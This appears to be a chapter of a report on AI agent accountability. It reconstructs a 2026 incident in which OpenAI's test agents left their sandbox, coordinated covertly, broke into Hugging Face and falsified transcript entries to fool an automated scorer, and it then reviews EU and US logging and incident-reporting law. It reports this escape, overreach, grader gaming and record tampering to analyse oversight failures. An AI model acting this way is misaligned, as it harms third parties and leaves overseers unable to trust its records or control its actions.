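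## What did the records show after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's production systems. Hugging Face shut them out on the third day. OpenAI took nine days to work out that its own agents were responsible, although it held the transcripts of their actions.

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test in which a model must find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the limits of what its models could do. Some of the tasks were impossible, and agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat. They left their test environment, and some falsified parts of the records of their actions.

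OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but they exchanged messages on an internal server that supplied them with software packages. About 1,200 agents used this improvised message board and about 700 joined the attack, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

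### From the first message to the final reports

Most of these dates come from the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August, the same day as the outside investigation. Times here and below are in UTC.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves the first message for other agents on the internal server. |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through the server. Around this time, an internal team sees agents using the message board and reaching the internet without permission. |
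| 26 June | Agents gain administrator access to the server. |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert. Responders trace it to an ExploitGym run and let the run continue. |
| 5 July | After the server fails, responders find the administrator-level break-in and take the server offline. |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests. |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and set up a new message board. |
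| 11 July | Agents get into Hugging Face's production servers. |
| 13 July | Hugging Face shuts them out. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing whose agents carried it out. |
| 19 July | An alert about OpenAI's own systems leads responders to ExploitGym. |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack. |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public. |
| 26 August | OpenAI and the outside investigators publish their reports. |

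Hugging Face dates the start of the campaign to 9 July, two days before the first break-in on OpenAI's list. It counts the agents' preparations on a third party's machine as part of the campaign.

### The signals that OpenAI missed

People at OpenAI saw signs of the problem at least three times before the attack. Around 26 May, an internal team noticed the message board and the forbidden internet access. On 27 June, responders found that agents in an ExploitGym run were using the server to exchange messages and to reach other parts of the network. On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

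The third sign came late on 4 July, when the agents used the server so heavily that it failed. Responders then found an unauthorised administrator account. They rebuilt the server, withdrew the shared password that the agents had been using and reported the weakness to the software's maker. But the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents didn't realise that the message board existed or that it mattered. OpenAI restarted the tests on 7 July, and an agent was back on the internet by 00:06 on 8 July.

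| What happened | Started | Discovered | Delay | How |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents exchange messages | 12 May | about 26 May | 14 days | an internal team saw it |
| Agents gain administrator access | 26 June | 5 July | 9 days | the server had failed |
| Agents break into Hugging Face | 11 July | by 13 July (Hugging Face) | about 2 days | AI review of security logs |
| The same break-in | 11 July | 20 July (OpenAI) | 9 days | stolen credentials turned up in a search of stored files |

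The problem was worse than the first two delays suggest, because finding the fault didn't lead anyone to stop the behaviour behind it. On 27 June the responders had the right facts but treated them as an ordinary security matter. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some of the early signals could have led to an earlier response.

The alert on 19 July concerned unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems, which had played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. If the agents had left those systems alone after 13 July, OpenAI might have taken longer to make the connection to Hugging Face.

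None of the agents warned anyone. Wijk and colleagues had a model search all the agents' transcripts for cases where an agent considered alerting a person, and it found between three and six real ones.

### Would OpenAI's present monitoring have caught it?

OpenAI has since extended its use of software that checks a model's written reasoning and actions for signs of misbehaviour. It says its current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. In a separate preliminary test, a second model that reviews risky tool calls before they execute would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run OpenAI tried.

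The claim about written reasoning is plausible for this incident because the agents wrote openly about cheating, and a search by Wijk and colleagues found no sign that they had tried to disguise their reasoning. In general, though, a model's reasoning can leave out what it is really doing. OpenAI also improved its detection methods after studying this incident, so the result is weaker evidence about a new kind of misbehaviour. OpenAI doesn't give a false alarm rate, which matters a lot when tens of thousands of agents are running.

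An earlier alert also wouldn't have helped if staff had made the same decision as on 27 June. Under OpenAI's new procedure, staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. This may matter more than the additional monitoring, provided that staff follow the procedure when a pause would interrupt an expensive experiment.

### How the two companies connected their records

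When Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, its staff knew that autonomous agents had carried out the attack, but not which model the agents were using. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

A routine request connected OpenAI's agents to the attack on Hugging Face. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in someone else's account on an outside service. They asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials and learned that it had already replaced two of them because of the attack. Willison (2026) recounts these events in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, based on a talk that OpenAI gave in August.

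Hugging Face then reported that its own investigation had found the address of OpenAI's internal server and the same outside storage account. Each company had been investigating part of the same incident, and three shared details (the credentials, the address and the account) were enough to connect the two investigations. OpenAI's transcripts had recorded the attack, but neither company made the connection until they compared details. An operator that suspects its agents of causing harm elsewhere therefore has good reason to send such identifiers to the possible victim before it is certain.

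### What Hugging Face's logs showed

Hugging Face detected the attack with a language model that separates real signals from everyday noise in the company's security data. The system raised the alarm after connecting several events, none of which gave the agents away on its own. The break-in happened over a weekend, and Hugging Face later made sure that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. This suggests that the first warning took longer to reach a person, though Hugging Face doesn't say how long.

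Hugging Face published a fuller account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. Its summary describes about 17,600 actions in about 6,280 groups. The actions took place between 02:28 on 9 July and 14:14 on 13 July. Schneier (2026) quotes the summary at length in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*.

Hugging Face couldn't have reconstructed all this from its own logs. While fighting off the attack, its staff recovered some of the agents' logs from the third party's machine, which the agents had used as a base, and matched them with Hugging Face's server records. Most victims won't get an attacker's logs, so this level of detail is unusual.

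The investigators at Hugging Face also used AI to read the records. They first tried leading models hosted by other companies, but those models' safety filters blocked the work. The logs were full of real attack commands, and the filters couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The investigators then switched to GLM-5.2, a model anyone can download, and ran it on the company's own machines. Hugging Face says this reduced days of work to hours and kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company. It advises others to choose and test such a model before an incident.

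The logs were less reliable as evidence of the agents' motives. Hugging Face concluded that the agents were trying to steal the solutions to the test, and OpenAI (2026) gave much the same explanation on 21 July. Wijk and colleagues, who could read the agents' reasoning, reached a different conclusion. They used a model to label the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It labelled 97 as seeking information about how the test was scored, and 89 as seeking solutions or records of earlier attempts. When limited to one main motive per agent, it labelled about 60% as seeking scoring information and about 30% as seeking solutions or records.

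The investigators didn't have time to check these labels carefully, and they consider the two motives hard to separate. Still, the transcripts make it doubtful that stealing the answers was the agents' only motive. A victim that sees an intruder copy a file of test data can't easily tell whether the intruder wants the answers or clues about how the test is marked.

A third record came from a security monitoring service that neither company controlled. According to SC Media's *Dead drops in public*, the service had automatically listed 544 files that the agents left in two public stores, and had retrieved 510 of them. The uploads cover only about eight and a half hours of a campaign that lasted around 108 hours. They end at 01:38 on 12 July, which fits Wijk and colleagues' finding that many agents stopped at about 01:30 that night.

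### The transcripts and the message board

Wijk and colleagues worked mainly from two sources, one of which was a copy of the message board. It had about 1.2 million entries that followed the agents' naming convention, most of them fragments of files that agents had split up to share. Once the fragments were reassembled, the copy contained over 70,000 messages and files.

The second source was a set of about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and unedited reasoning. OpenAI attested that it had removed nothing from them, and the investigators saw no sign that it had. But the transcripts were still a poor record in three ways.

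The records gave approximate times for the start and end of each run but none for the actions in between, and OpenAI said it couldn't reconstruct the missing times within the time and computing power available. The investigators estimated them instead. Whenever an agent had seen the real time, for instance by asking its computer for the date, they used that as a fixed point and spread the actions evenly between fixed points. To test the method, they hid about 139,000 known times one by one and estimated each from its neighbours. Half of the estimates were within about 12 seconds of the real time, 99.8% were within five minutes, and the worst was about nine hours off. However, known times tend to cluster, so the test is weak evidence of how accurate the estimates are in long stretches without any.

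Most transcripts also had small gaps. When an agent's working environment reset, the record of its latest activity disappeared, and some transcripts ended too early. One agent wrote that it saw messages of its own that it didn't remember sending.

Finally, agents had falsified entries in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%. All the cases the investigators found were small tests that were easy to spot. The true number is probably somewhat higher, because the automated search missed at least one agent that the investigators knew had falsified entries. When agents discussed falsifying transcripts in the reasoning the investigators read, the aim was always to fool the automated scorer, never a person. The agents expected the scorer to read their transcripts to check how they had got their answers. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI ran no such check.

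OpenAI's report seems to conflict with this finding. It says that none of the attempts OpenAI observed to manipulate these records affected the logs its graders or monitors see, but Wijk and colleagues found false outputs in the transcripts OpenAI gave them. The two reports may refer to different logs, or the logs may have been unaltered but contained false outputs. Neither report settles which explanation is right, and the outside investigators didn't see OpenAI's text before publication.

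### Tracing 100 messages to their authors

The investigators needed to know how much of the agents' activity the transcripts covered. They could test this because they had two records of the same events. If an agent posted a message, its transcript should contain the step that posted it.

An AI analyst searched every transcript to find which agent had written each of 100 messages. The messages were drawn at random from those that agents posted between 7 and 13 July, excluding shared files.

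| Result | Messages |
|---|---|
| Found the author and the exact step | 93 |
| Found the author but not the step | 6 |
| Found no author | 1 |

From this sample, Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents in their collection were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board, and that the transcripts contained a bit over 90% of it. "Well over" is slightly stronger than the sample supports, because one miss in 100 is consistent with a true share as low as about 95%. For the share of activity whose exact steps appear in the transcripts, the plausible range is about 86% to 97%.

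The investigators' first collection was much worse. It held about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI staff had picked by searching for signs of the attack. In an earlier sample, 15 messages concerned Hugging Face, and the investigators could trace only three of them to an author in those transcripts. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger scale and estimated the coverage at roughly 30%. It then supplied the transcripts of every ExploitGym run from that week that mentioned the message board, 1,196 in total.

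Any investigator given a selection of logs can use the same method if there is another record to sample from. Here the sample came from the main message board, so it couldn't reveal agents that communicated only elsewhere. OpenAI estimated that the main board held at least 95% of the messages that passed through the server. The investigators found this consistent with what they had seen, but didn't check it carefully.

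### Why nobody could exclude later edits

Tracing messages from the board to the transcripts could reveal gaps in the transcripts, but not messages that someone had deleted from the board. Wijk and colleagues therefore searched the transcripts for attempts by agents to remove or change messages. They found attempts but no successful ones.

OpenAI didn't copy the board until 20 July. Agents had regained administrator access to the server on 13 July, and on 19 July they took over much of the system it ran on. An agent with that access could probably have changed old messages, and the investigators had no transcripts from after 13 July that might have shown it doing so. They thought significant changes were unlikely, partly because the agents had little reason to make them, but couldn't rule them out. A checkpoint of the board from 13 July, stored where the agents couldn't reach it, would have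 let the investigators test for later changes.

The transcripts raised a similar doubt. Many agents wanted to erase earlier entries, and the investigators found no case in which one succeeded, but a perfect deletion would leave nothing to find. Their best argument that this didn't happen is that skill usually develops in stages. They would have expected to see some half-successful attempts before a flawless one, and they saw only crude tests. This is reasonable, but it concerns what the agents could do by 13 July, and the agents gained more access in the following week.

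### AI analysts

The investigators had six days at OpenAI's offices to study the 1,300 transcripts, many of which ran to millions of tokens. A million tokens is roughly 750,000 words, which would take a person about 50 hours to read. Even if each transcript had been only that long, one person would have needed more than 30 working years to read them all.

They therefore had agents running GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, often with one agent directing many others. The agents searched all the transcripts for twelve kinds of behaviour, rated what they found and wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. OpenAI supplied the computing credits for free, worth about $400,000 in total, or roughly $300 per transcript. Like Hugging Face, the investigators ran into safety filters at first, and OpenAI had to give them a version of the model without the filters.

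The analysts made mistakes that took the investigators some time to notice. One left out a large amount of data while preparing a chart. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The search for agents that had considered alerting a person returned ten cases, at least four of which were false positives.

GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code with a harmless-sounding description, and GPT-5.6 Sol's account didn't make clear that this was deceptive. These errors are harder to correct than a missing block of data because they all make the agents look better than they were.

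GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models under investigation, though only about 5% of the agents ran on it. The rest ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had restricted access to. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that their analysts had lied, but weren't confident they would have noticed any lies. Having another company's model read some of the transcripts would have been a useful check, if OpenAI had allowed them to leave its systems.

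The investigators believe that a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of these errors, but they also say they could not have done the work in the time available without AI. The findings in their report therefore vary in reliability. The count of traced messages comes from a defined procedure that others can repeat, and OpenAI did repeat an earlier version of it. The descriptions of what agents were thinking often depend on a summary that no person fully checked.

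### The terms of the investigation

OpenAI invited the investigators and set many of the conditions. It chose the period they could examine, 26 June to 13 July, and agreed with them on seven questions about the agents' behaviour. The investigators could request data but couldn't search OpenAI's systems. They could describe the general scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information from the published report. OpenAI allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning in that report, compared with more than 100 in the private version. It also commented on the report's structure, emphasis and tone.

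The case against such terms is strong, because the company under investigation decided what the investigators saw, paid for their computing and approved the text. Wijk and colleagues also admit that they knew a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders, and that this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction.

The investigators reply that they stand by their substantive conclusions and took no payment apart from the credits. They also negotiated a safeguard, a statement at the top of the report on whether OpenAI had removed anything important without an acceptable explanation in the text. They state there that it hadn't. The safeguard has some value because readers would have learned that an important gap existed, but they still have to trust the investigators' judgement of what was important.

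The history of the visits also partly supports them. OpenAI had originally planned a two-day visit at the end of July. Afterwards, the investigators wrote that they couldn't draw confident conclusions, and OpenAI invited them back in early and mid-August, with more data each time. The investigators didn't learn until the third visit that agents had succeeded in falsifying entries. A company that only wanted a favourable report could have stopped after the first visit. But under the original terms, the report would have missed one of its main findings, and the investigators had no power to insist on more visits or data.

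The fixed dates are harder to defend. They exclude the first messages in May, the internal team's observation on 26 May and the week after 13 July in which the agents attacked OpenAI's own systems. The seven questions also leave out OpenAI's safeguards and its handling of the incident. The outside report therefore covers a good deal of what the agents did, but the account of who at OpenAI noticed what, and why nobody stopped the tests sooner, comes almost entirely from OpenAI. A standing investigator with legal powers could have asked for the messages that the on-call staff exchanged on 27 June.

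## What do laws and standards require of logs and incident reports?

The outside investigators saw OpenAI's transcripts because OpenAI invited them, but a law can require a company to keep such records and report what went wrong. The European Union's AI Act requires both, mainly for systems it classes as high-risk, and its logging duties don't apply until December 2027.

### Which agents are high-risk?

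The Act has no separate category for agents. An AI system can be high-risk because of its use or the product it belongs to. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as recruitment, credit scoring, education and border control. Annex I lists EU product laws, including those for medical devices and toys. A system is high-risk under Annex I if it is a product covered by these laws, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an outside safety assessment.

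The wholesaler's invoice agent is on neither list, so the Act doesn't require a log of the Halden payment, however large the sum. If the wholesaler used an agent to rank applicants for a warehouse job, that agent would be high-risk, because Annex III covers recruitment.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) are meant to help companies decide such cases. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the draft also covers agents that coordinate linked actions that serve a high-risk purpose. The wholesaler therefore probably couldn't avoid the rules by having one agent collect applications, a second score them and a third send the rejections.

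The Act calls the operator a "deployer". The "provider" is the company that develops a system and sells it under its own name, and it has the heavier duties. An operator can become a provider by accident. If the wholesaler buys a general office agent and sets it to rank applicants, it changes the system's purpose and takes on the provider's duties. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, then requires the original maker to supply documentation, known failure modes and technical access, unless the maker has clearly specified that nobody may turn its product into a high-risk system. Makers of general agents have good reason to put that restriction in their terms, and the wholesaler would then have a provider's duties without the maker's help.

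The same regulation postponed the start of the high-risk rules from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I. The European Parliament and Council say they did this mainly because the technical standards and the national authorities that are supposed to enforce the rules were behind schedule.

If a system is already on the market when the rules start to apply, the rules cover it only once its design changes significantly. (Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.) An agent that goes on sale in November 2027 could therefore stay outside the logging rules for years. But agents change often, and it isn't clear whether putting a new model into the same harness would count as a significant change.

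### What does Article 12 require, and what does it leave open?

The Act's logging rule is short. In the current text, the European Commission's *Article 12*, a high-risk system must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" over its lifetime. The log has to cover events that are relevant for three purposes:

- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk, or in which someone has substantially modified it
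- helping the provider monitor the system after sale
- helping the deployer monitor it in use

The Act lists required log fields only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. The log must record when each use started and ended, which database the system searched, the input that led to a match and who verified the result. The appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* notes that the Act doesn't specify what data other systems must record.

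Suppose the applicant agent's log contains only metadata, so it lists 300 successful calls to rank_applicant but not the scores or the text the model read. A regulator could reasonably object that nobody can identify a risk of discrimination from this log. But the provider could reply that Article 12 doesn't mention scores, prompts or tool arguments, and no court has settled the point.

Article 12 also doesn't require a hash chain, a signature or an outside checkpoint, and it doesn't specify who must write the record. An ordinary text file that the harness writes and the wholesaler can edit might satisfy it. The Act's cybersecurity requirement, Article 15, covers attacks by unauthorized outsiders and doesn't address an owner who rewrites its own log.

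The loose wording can be defended because the same article has to cover a heart monitor, an exam-marking system and an agent that reads job applications, and one list of fields would suit few of them. A legal requirement for hash chains would also not have helped with the calls that SWE-agent dropped from its logs. The article's failure to specify who writes the record is harder to defend. As Zhao points out, the article also doesn't specify which records would settle a given claim, so a company can meet the logging duty and still be unable to show that a person approved every rejection.

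### How long must companies keep logs?

Article 19 of the EU AI Act requires providers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, or longer if the system's purpose calls for it. Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers. Other EU or national law, particularly data protection law, can set a different period.

Six months is a clear improvement on the 30 days that the wholesaler keeps its invoice logs. But the wholesaler's duty doesn't cover a log that the agent's maker stores on its own servers and the wholesaler can't control. The model developer's copy of the requests may fall outside both articles, because the developer of a model isn't necessarily the provider of the high-risk system built on it.

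According to the IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, most mid-sized companies have retention policies but often can't prove that the policies cover their AI systems or that anyone knows how to retrieve the logs.

The minimum is also short compared with the time regulators have to act. The European Commission's AI Office now supervises most systems in which one company or group developed both the model and the system around it. It can impose fines for up to five years after an infringement, but the logs could be gone after six months. Its inspectors can enter premises, copy records and question staff. It can also order a company to retain data, but the order only protects records that still exist, so the AI Office has to suspect something within the first six months to be sure of a complete log.

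### When does an incident have to reach a regulator?

Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents. The Act defines these as incidents or malfunctions that directly or indirectly lead to death, serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

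Under the European Commission's *Article 73*, the provider must report as soon as it has established that its system caused the incident, or that this is reasonably likely. The latest date depends on the type of incident:

- 15 days after the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of it, in ordinary cases
- 10 days if someone has died
- 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure, or for a "widespread infringement", which is unlawful conduct that harms people in several member states

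The first report may be incomplete, which is sensible because investigators can easily need more than 15 days to find the cause of an agent's failure. The report goes to the authority in the country where the incident occurred, or to the AI Office for the systems it supervises. A deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately tell the provider, and then the authorities. If it can't reach the provider, it has to follow Article 73 itself.

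The provider must then investigate. Article 73 requires it to inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. For an agent, such alterations would presumably include deleting a bad note from its memory or changing its standing instructions. The article doesn't cover cases where a model developer retires the version that failed, which the provider may be unable to prevent.

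artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives 2 August 2026 as the date on which the article came into force. In practice it has little effect yet, because the rules that determine which systems are high-risk don't apply until the end of 2027.

### General-purpose models and the research exemption

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have separate duties, which the July amendments didn't postpone, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*. Article 55 covers models with "systemic risk", meaning those powerful enough to cause large-scale harm. It requires their developers to track and document serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay", according to the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya.

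The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign voluntarily, defines this phrase with specific reporting deadlines. Signatories have two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. The Commission has also published a reporting template, according to MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models*.

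The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), its powers include demanding documents, obtaining access to models and imposing fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The attack on Hugging Face may fall outside Article 55. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* explains that the duties apply once a model is on the market, whereas OpenAI says the main driver of the attack was an internal research model it had never released. The Act also excludes research, testing and development before release.

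There are two arguments on the other side. First, the European Commission's question-and-answer document *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) says that a model also counts as being on the market if its developer builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. Purely internal use is exempt only if the model doesn't have systemic risk, and OpenAI's research model may well have had it. Second, Article 55 requires developers to assess risks that stem from a model's "development", which would make little sense if the duties began only at release.

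The Act's definition of "putting into service", which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* quotes, weakens the first argument. For a company's own use, the term means use "in the Union" for the system's intended purpose, and a security test on servers outside Europe may not meet either condition. The exclusion for research doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. OpenAI's agents did reach the real internet, but OpenAI had meant the test to stay in a closed environment. On the wording alone, OpenAI seems to have the better case for the research model. This result is odd because the reporting duty then doesn't cover a developer's least tested models, which sometimes run with safeguards switched off.

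On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had hacked into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. Foo reported the next day, in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, that the Commission was talking to OpenAI and Anthropic about hacking incidents. In August, the Commission sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, describes this as the Commission's first regulatory move under the Act.

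### What do the draft standards add?

Standards are supposed to supply the detail that Article 12 lacks. Once the Commission cites a European standard in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act.

Two draft standards deal directly with logging. The international draft, ISO/IEC 24970, describes common logging capabilities for AI systems and a way to structure the recorded events. The European draft, prEN 18229-1, covers logging together with transparency and human oversight, and hasn't been formally adopted. Zhao found that standards bodies were still drafting their logging guidance in September 2026. Until a European standard is final and cited, providers have to judge for themselves what an adequate log contains.

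In the United States, NIST's AI 300-1 and AI 200-2 were both initial public drafts in September. AI 300-1 covers documentation of datasets and models only, and leaves whole systems to future work. A document that follows it could describe the applicant agent's model in detail and omit the approval step, the tools and the permissions. AI 200-2 covers evaluation and warns that benchmarks often measure a stand-in for the quality of interest. Zhao asked NIST that month to have developers document tool definitions together with the model, since a change to either can alter what an agent does.

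Of the drafts Zhao compares, the one on agent identity by Kasselman and colleagues sets the strictest requirements for the log itself. It requires tamper-evident audit records from which someone can reconstruct an agent's behaviour and permissions. But it lets each operator set the criteria for compliance, and it creates no legal duty.

Companies should be careful with products that promise compliance with the Act. The first version of Sharif's log format, from March 2026, states that Article 12(2) requires logs to follow recognised standards or common specifications. Article 12 contains no such requirement. A hash-chained log may be a good idea, but a vendor can't truthfully say that Article 12 requires one.

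### California and New York

Two American states have reporting laws for developers of frontier models, the largest and most capable ones. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026 and applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", of which there are four kinds:

- someone gains access to the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), changes them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury
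- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and this leads to death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

The developer must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering the incident. If there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury, it must tell an authority such as the police within 24 hours.

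The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so probably only the fourth kind could cover it. The agents did falsify records to fool an automated scorer. The developer itself is the first to judge whether that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe, which the law measures in dozens of deaths or a billion dollars of damage.

New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, follows California's approach and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers must report incidents to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services within 72 hours, a shorter deadline than California's. The governor's office said in its announcement of the law that the 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred.

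| Law | Who reports | Latest report | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | provider of a high-risk system | 2, 10 or 15 days after awareness | national authority or AI Office |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | developer of a model with systemic risk | "without undue delay" | AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate |
| California, SB 53 | frontier developer | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services, or another authority if there is imminent danger |
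| New York, RAISE Act | large frontier developer | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred | office in the Department of Financial Services |

Neither state law would help explain the Halden payment, because a wholesaler isn't a frontier developer. Both laws also mainly cover reports rather than the logs behind them. After the July attack, state officials had to use general legal powers to secure the evidence. The Next Web reports that 15 states told OpenAI to preserve its documents, and that Alabama's attorney general later sent a subpoena.

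Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, wants the law to go further and make companies publish their agents' traces, including what engineers asked for. Publication would have let outsiders check OpenAI's account much sooner. It could also have spread working attack methods and stolen passwords, so it seems safer to require companies to give the full traces to a regulator and publish an edited version.

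### Does the law oblige anyone to look?

Almost all of these deadlines start when someone becomes aware of an incident, discovers it or determines that it happened, and none of them limits how long discovery can take.

In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI connected its agents to the attack 69 days after the agents' first message, and told the public the next day. OpenAI would have met a five-day limit that started when it made the connection. A regulator could argue that OpenAI became aware earlier, when staff saw the first signs, but would have to show what those staff understood at the time.

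The problem is worse for unnoticed corruption, as a second invented example shows. Suppose that on its first day, the wholesaler's applicant agent saves a note that people with gaps in their employment are unreliable. It then marks down parents returning to work, most of them women. The applicants receive ordinary rejections and don't complain. On day 200, a manager compares the rankings with the applications and sees the pattern.

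This could well be a serious incident, because it may breach EU rules against discrimination. The provider has until day 215 to report it, and nobody has missed a deadline. But with logs kept for six months, about 183 days, the entries from the first 17 days are already gone, including those from the run in which the agent wrote the note. Without the manager's comparison, the provider would have had nothing to report.

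The European Commission's *Article 72* imposes the strongest duty to look for problems. It requires providers of high-risk systems to have a monitoring system that "actively and systematically" collects and analyses data on how their products perform after sale. *Recital 155*, which explains this duty, mentions systems that continue to learn after sale. An agent that saves notes for itself has a similar weakness.

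Article 72 requires the provider to check whether the system still meets the Act's requirements, and the effort only has to be proportionate to the risk. It doesn't set a sample size, a required catch rate or a maximum time to discovery. The provider may also have little data to check, since it receives whatever data its customers share. In this case the wholesaler is the one that has the applications and knows whom it hired.

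Deployers have their own duty to monitor under Article 26, but what they must do depends largely on the provider's instructions for use. If the provider instructs the wholesaler to have a person re-rank 20 random applications a month without seeing the agent's scores, the wholesaler has to do it. If the provider only recommends "regular monitoring", a weekly glance at a dashboard might be enough. The Act also requires that the people overseeing a system can stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily, but someone who is aware of the bias can still miss errors.

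The July amendments made a common minimum for monitoring less likely. The Commission was originally supposed to adopt a binding template for monitoring plans. It now has to publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027, three months before the first high-risk rules apply. The European Parliament and Council wanted to let providers fit monitoring to their own organisation. That flexibility is reasonable for the form of a plan, but a voluntary template can't guarantee that anyone will check any rankings.

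If a company doesn't investigate or disclose a problem, the law offers one alternative. JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies to combat deepfakes and cyber threats* (2026) describes confidential channels through which employees and users can report suspected violations. Such a channel might have been useful in May, when an internal team at OpenAI saw the agents on the internet. But it only works if someone has noticed the problem, so it doesn't help the rejected applicants.

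### The case against heavier duties

Objections about cost have had the most effect on the law so far. The European Parliament and Council found that the Act had created a heavier burden than expected, and that starting the high-risk rules without finished standards would raise costs significantly. A provider that builds its logging system in 2026 might have to rebuild it when the standard appears. Such costs are probably hardest on small companies. The amendments let small and medium-sized companies use a simplified form of quality management that was previously open only to the smallest companies.

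Broader reporting duties could also overwhelm the authorities. The invoice agent makes 0.4 errors a day, or about 100 in a year of 250 working days. If 10,000 companies ran similar agents and had to report every error, regulators would receive a million reports a year, nearly all about trivial mistakes. Article 73 gives an authority seven days to take appropriate measures after a notification, and authorities could not meet that deadline at that volume. So the high threshold for a serious incident is sensible, even though it excludes most of the corruption that agents cause.

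Keeping fuller logs for longer would expose more personal data. The applicant agent's log contains CVs and perhaps notes about illness or family. The Act leaves data protection law in place, so a company can't keep everything for five years just in case a regulator asks for it.

Reporting duties can discourage companies from checking their agents' work if regulators and newspapers treat a high number of reports as a sign of a bad company. A company that samples its agent's work every week will find more incidents than a competitor that never checks, and will have to report more of them.

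A narrower duty would avoid much of this. Regulators could require providers of high-risk systems to plant known errors in test copies of the work at regular intervals and keep the results, including how many errors the checks caught and how long that took. The test copies could use invented applicants, so they would contain no personal data. Regulators would need to see the results only during an inspection, and companies that checked more carefully would have better figures.

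## Who answers for harm, and what can the record prove?

Halden Print is still missing its €4,180. The bank paid the money into an account ending in 2208, and the wholesaler has a full log of the run. An investigator may be able to use that log and the bank's records to establish what each program and person did. Who must bear the loss also depends on contracts, national law and what each party could reasonably have done to prevent it.

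Halden has the simplest case. A customer that pays the wrong account usually still owes the money, so Halden needs only its invoice and a bank statement showing that the wholesaler's payment never arrived. The wholesaler then has to work out whether it can recover the loss from someone else.

| Party | What the wholesaler would have to establish | What the party would try to show |
|---|---|---|
| Holder of account 2208 | it received money that nobody owed it | the wholesaler did owe it the money |
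| Clerk | the clerk carelessly approved a wrong account | the screen showed 7731, or no account number |
| Harness maker | the harness changed the call, or hid the account number from the clerk | the harness passed on and displayed what the model requested |
| Supplier of the payment tool | the tool replaced 7731 with an outdated number | the call already contained 2208 |
| Model developer | the model obeyed an instruction hidden in the invoice, and the contract or the law makes the developer responsible for that | the contract left such checks to the operator |
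| Bank | the bank received a request to pay 7731 | the signed request named 2208 |

A good log would establish many of the facts in this table, and an approval record would also show who permitted the payment. But the log wouldn't show whether the clerk was careless, because that depends on facts outside it, such as the clerk's training and whether other wholesalers compare account numbers with a supplier file before they pay.

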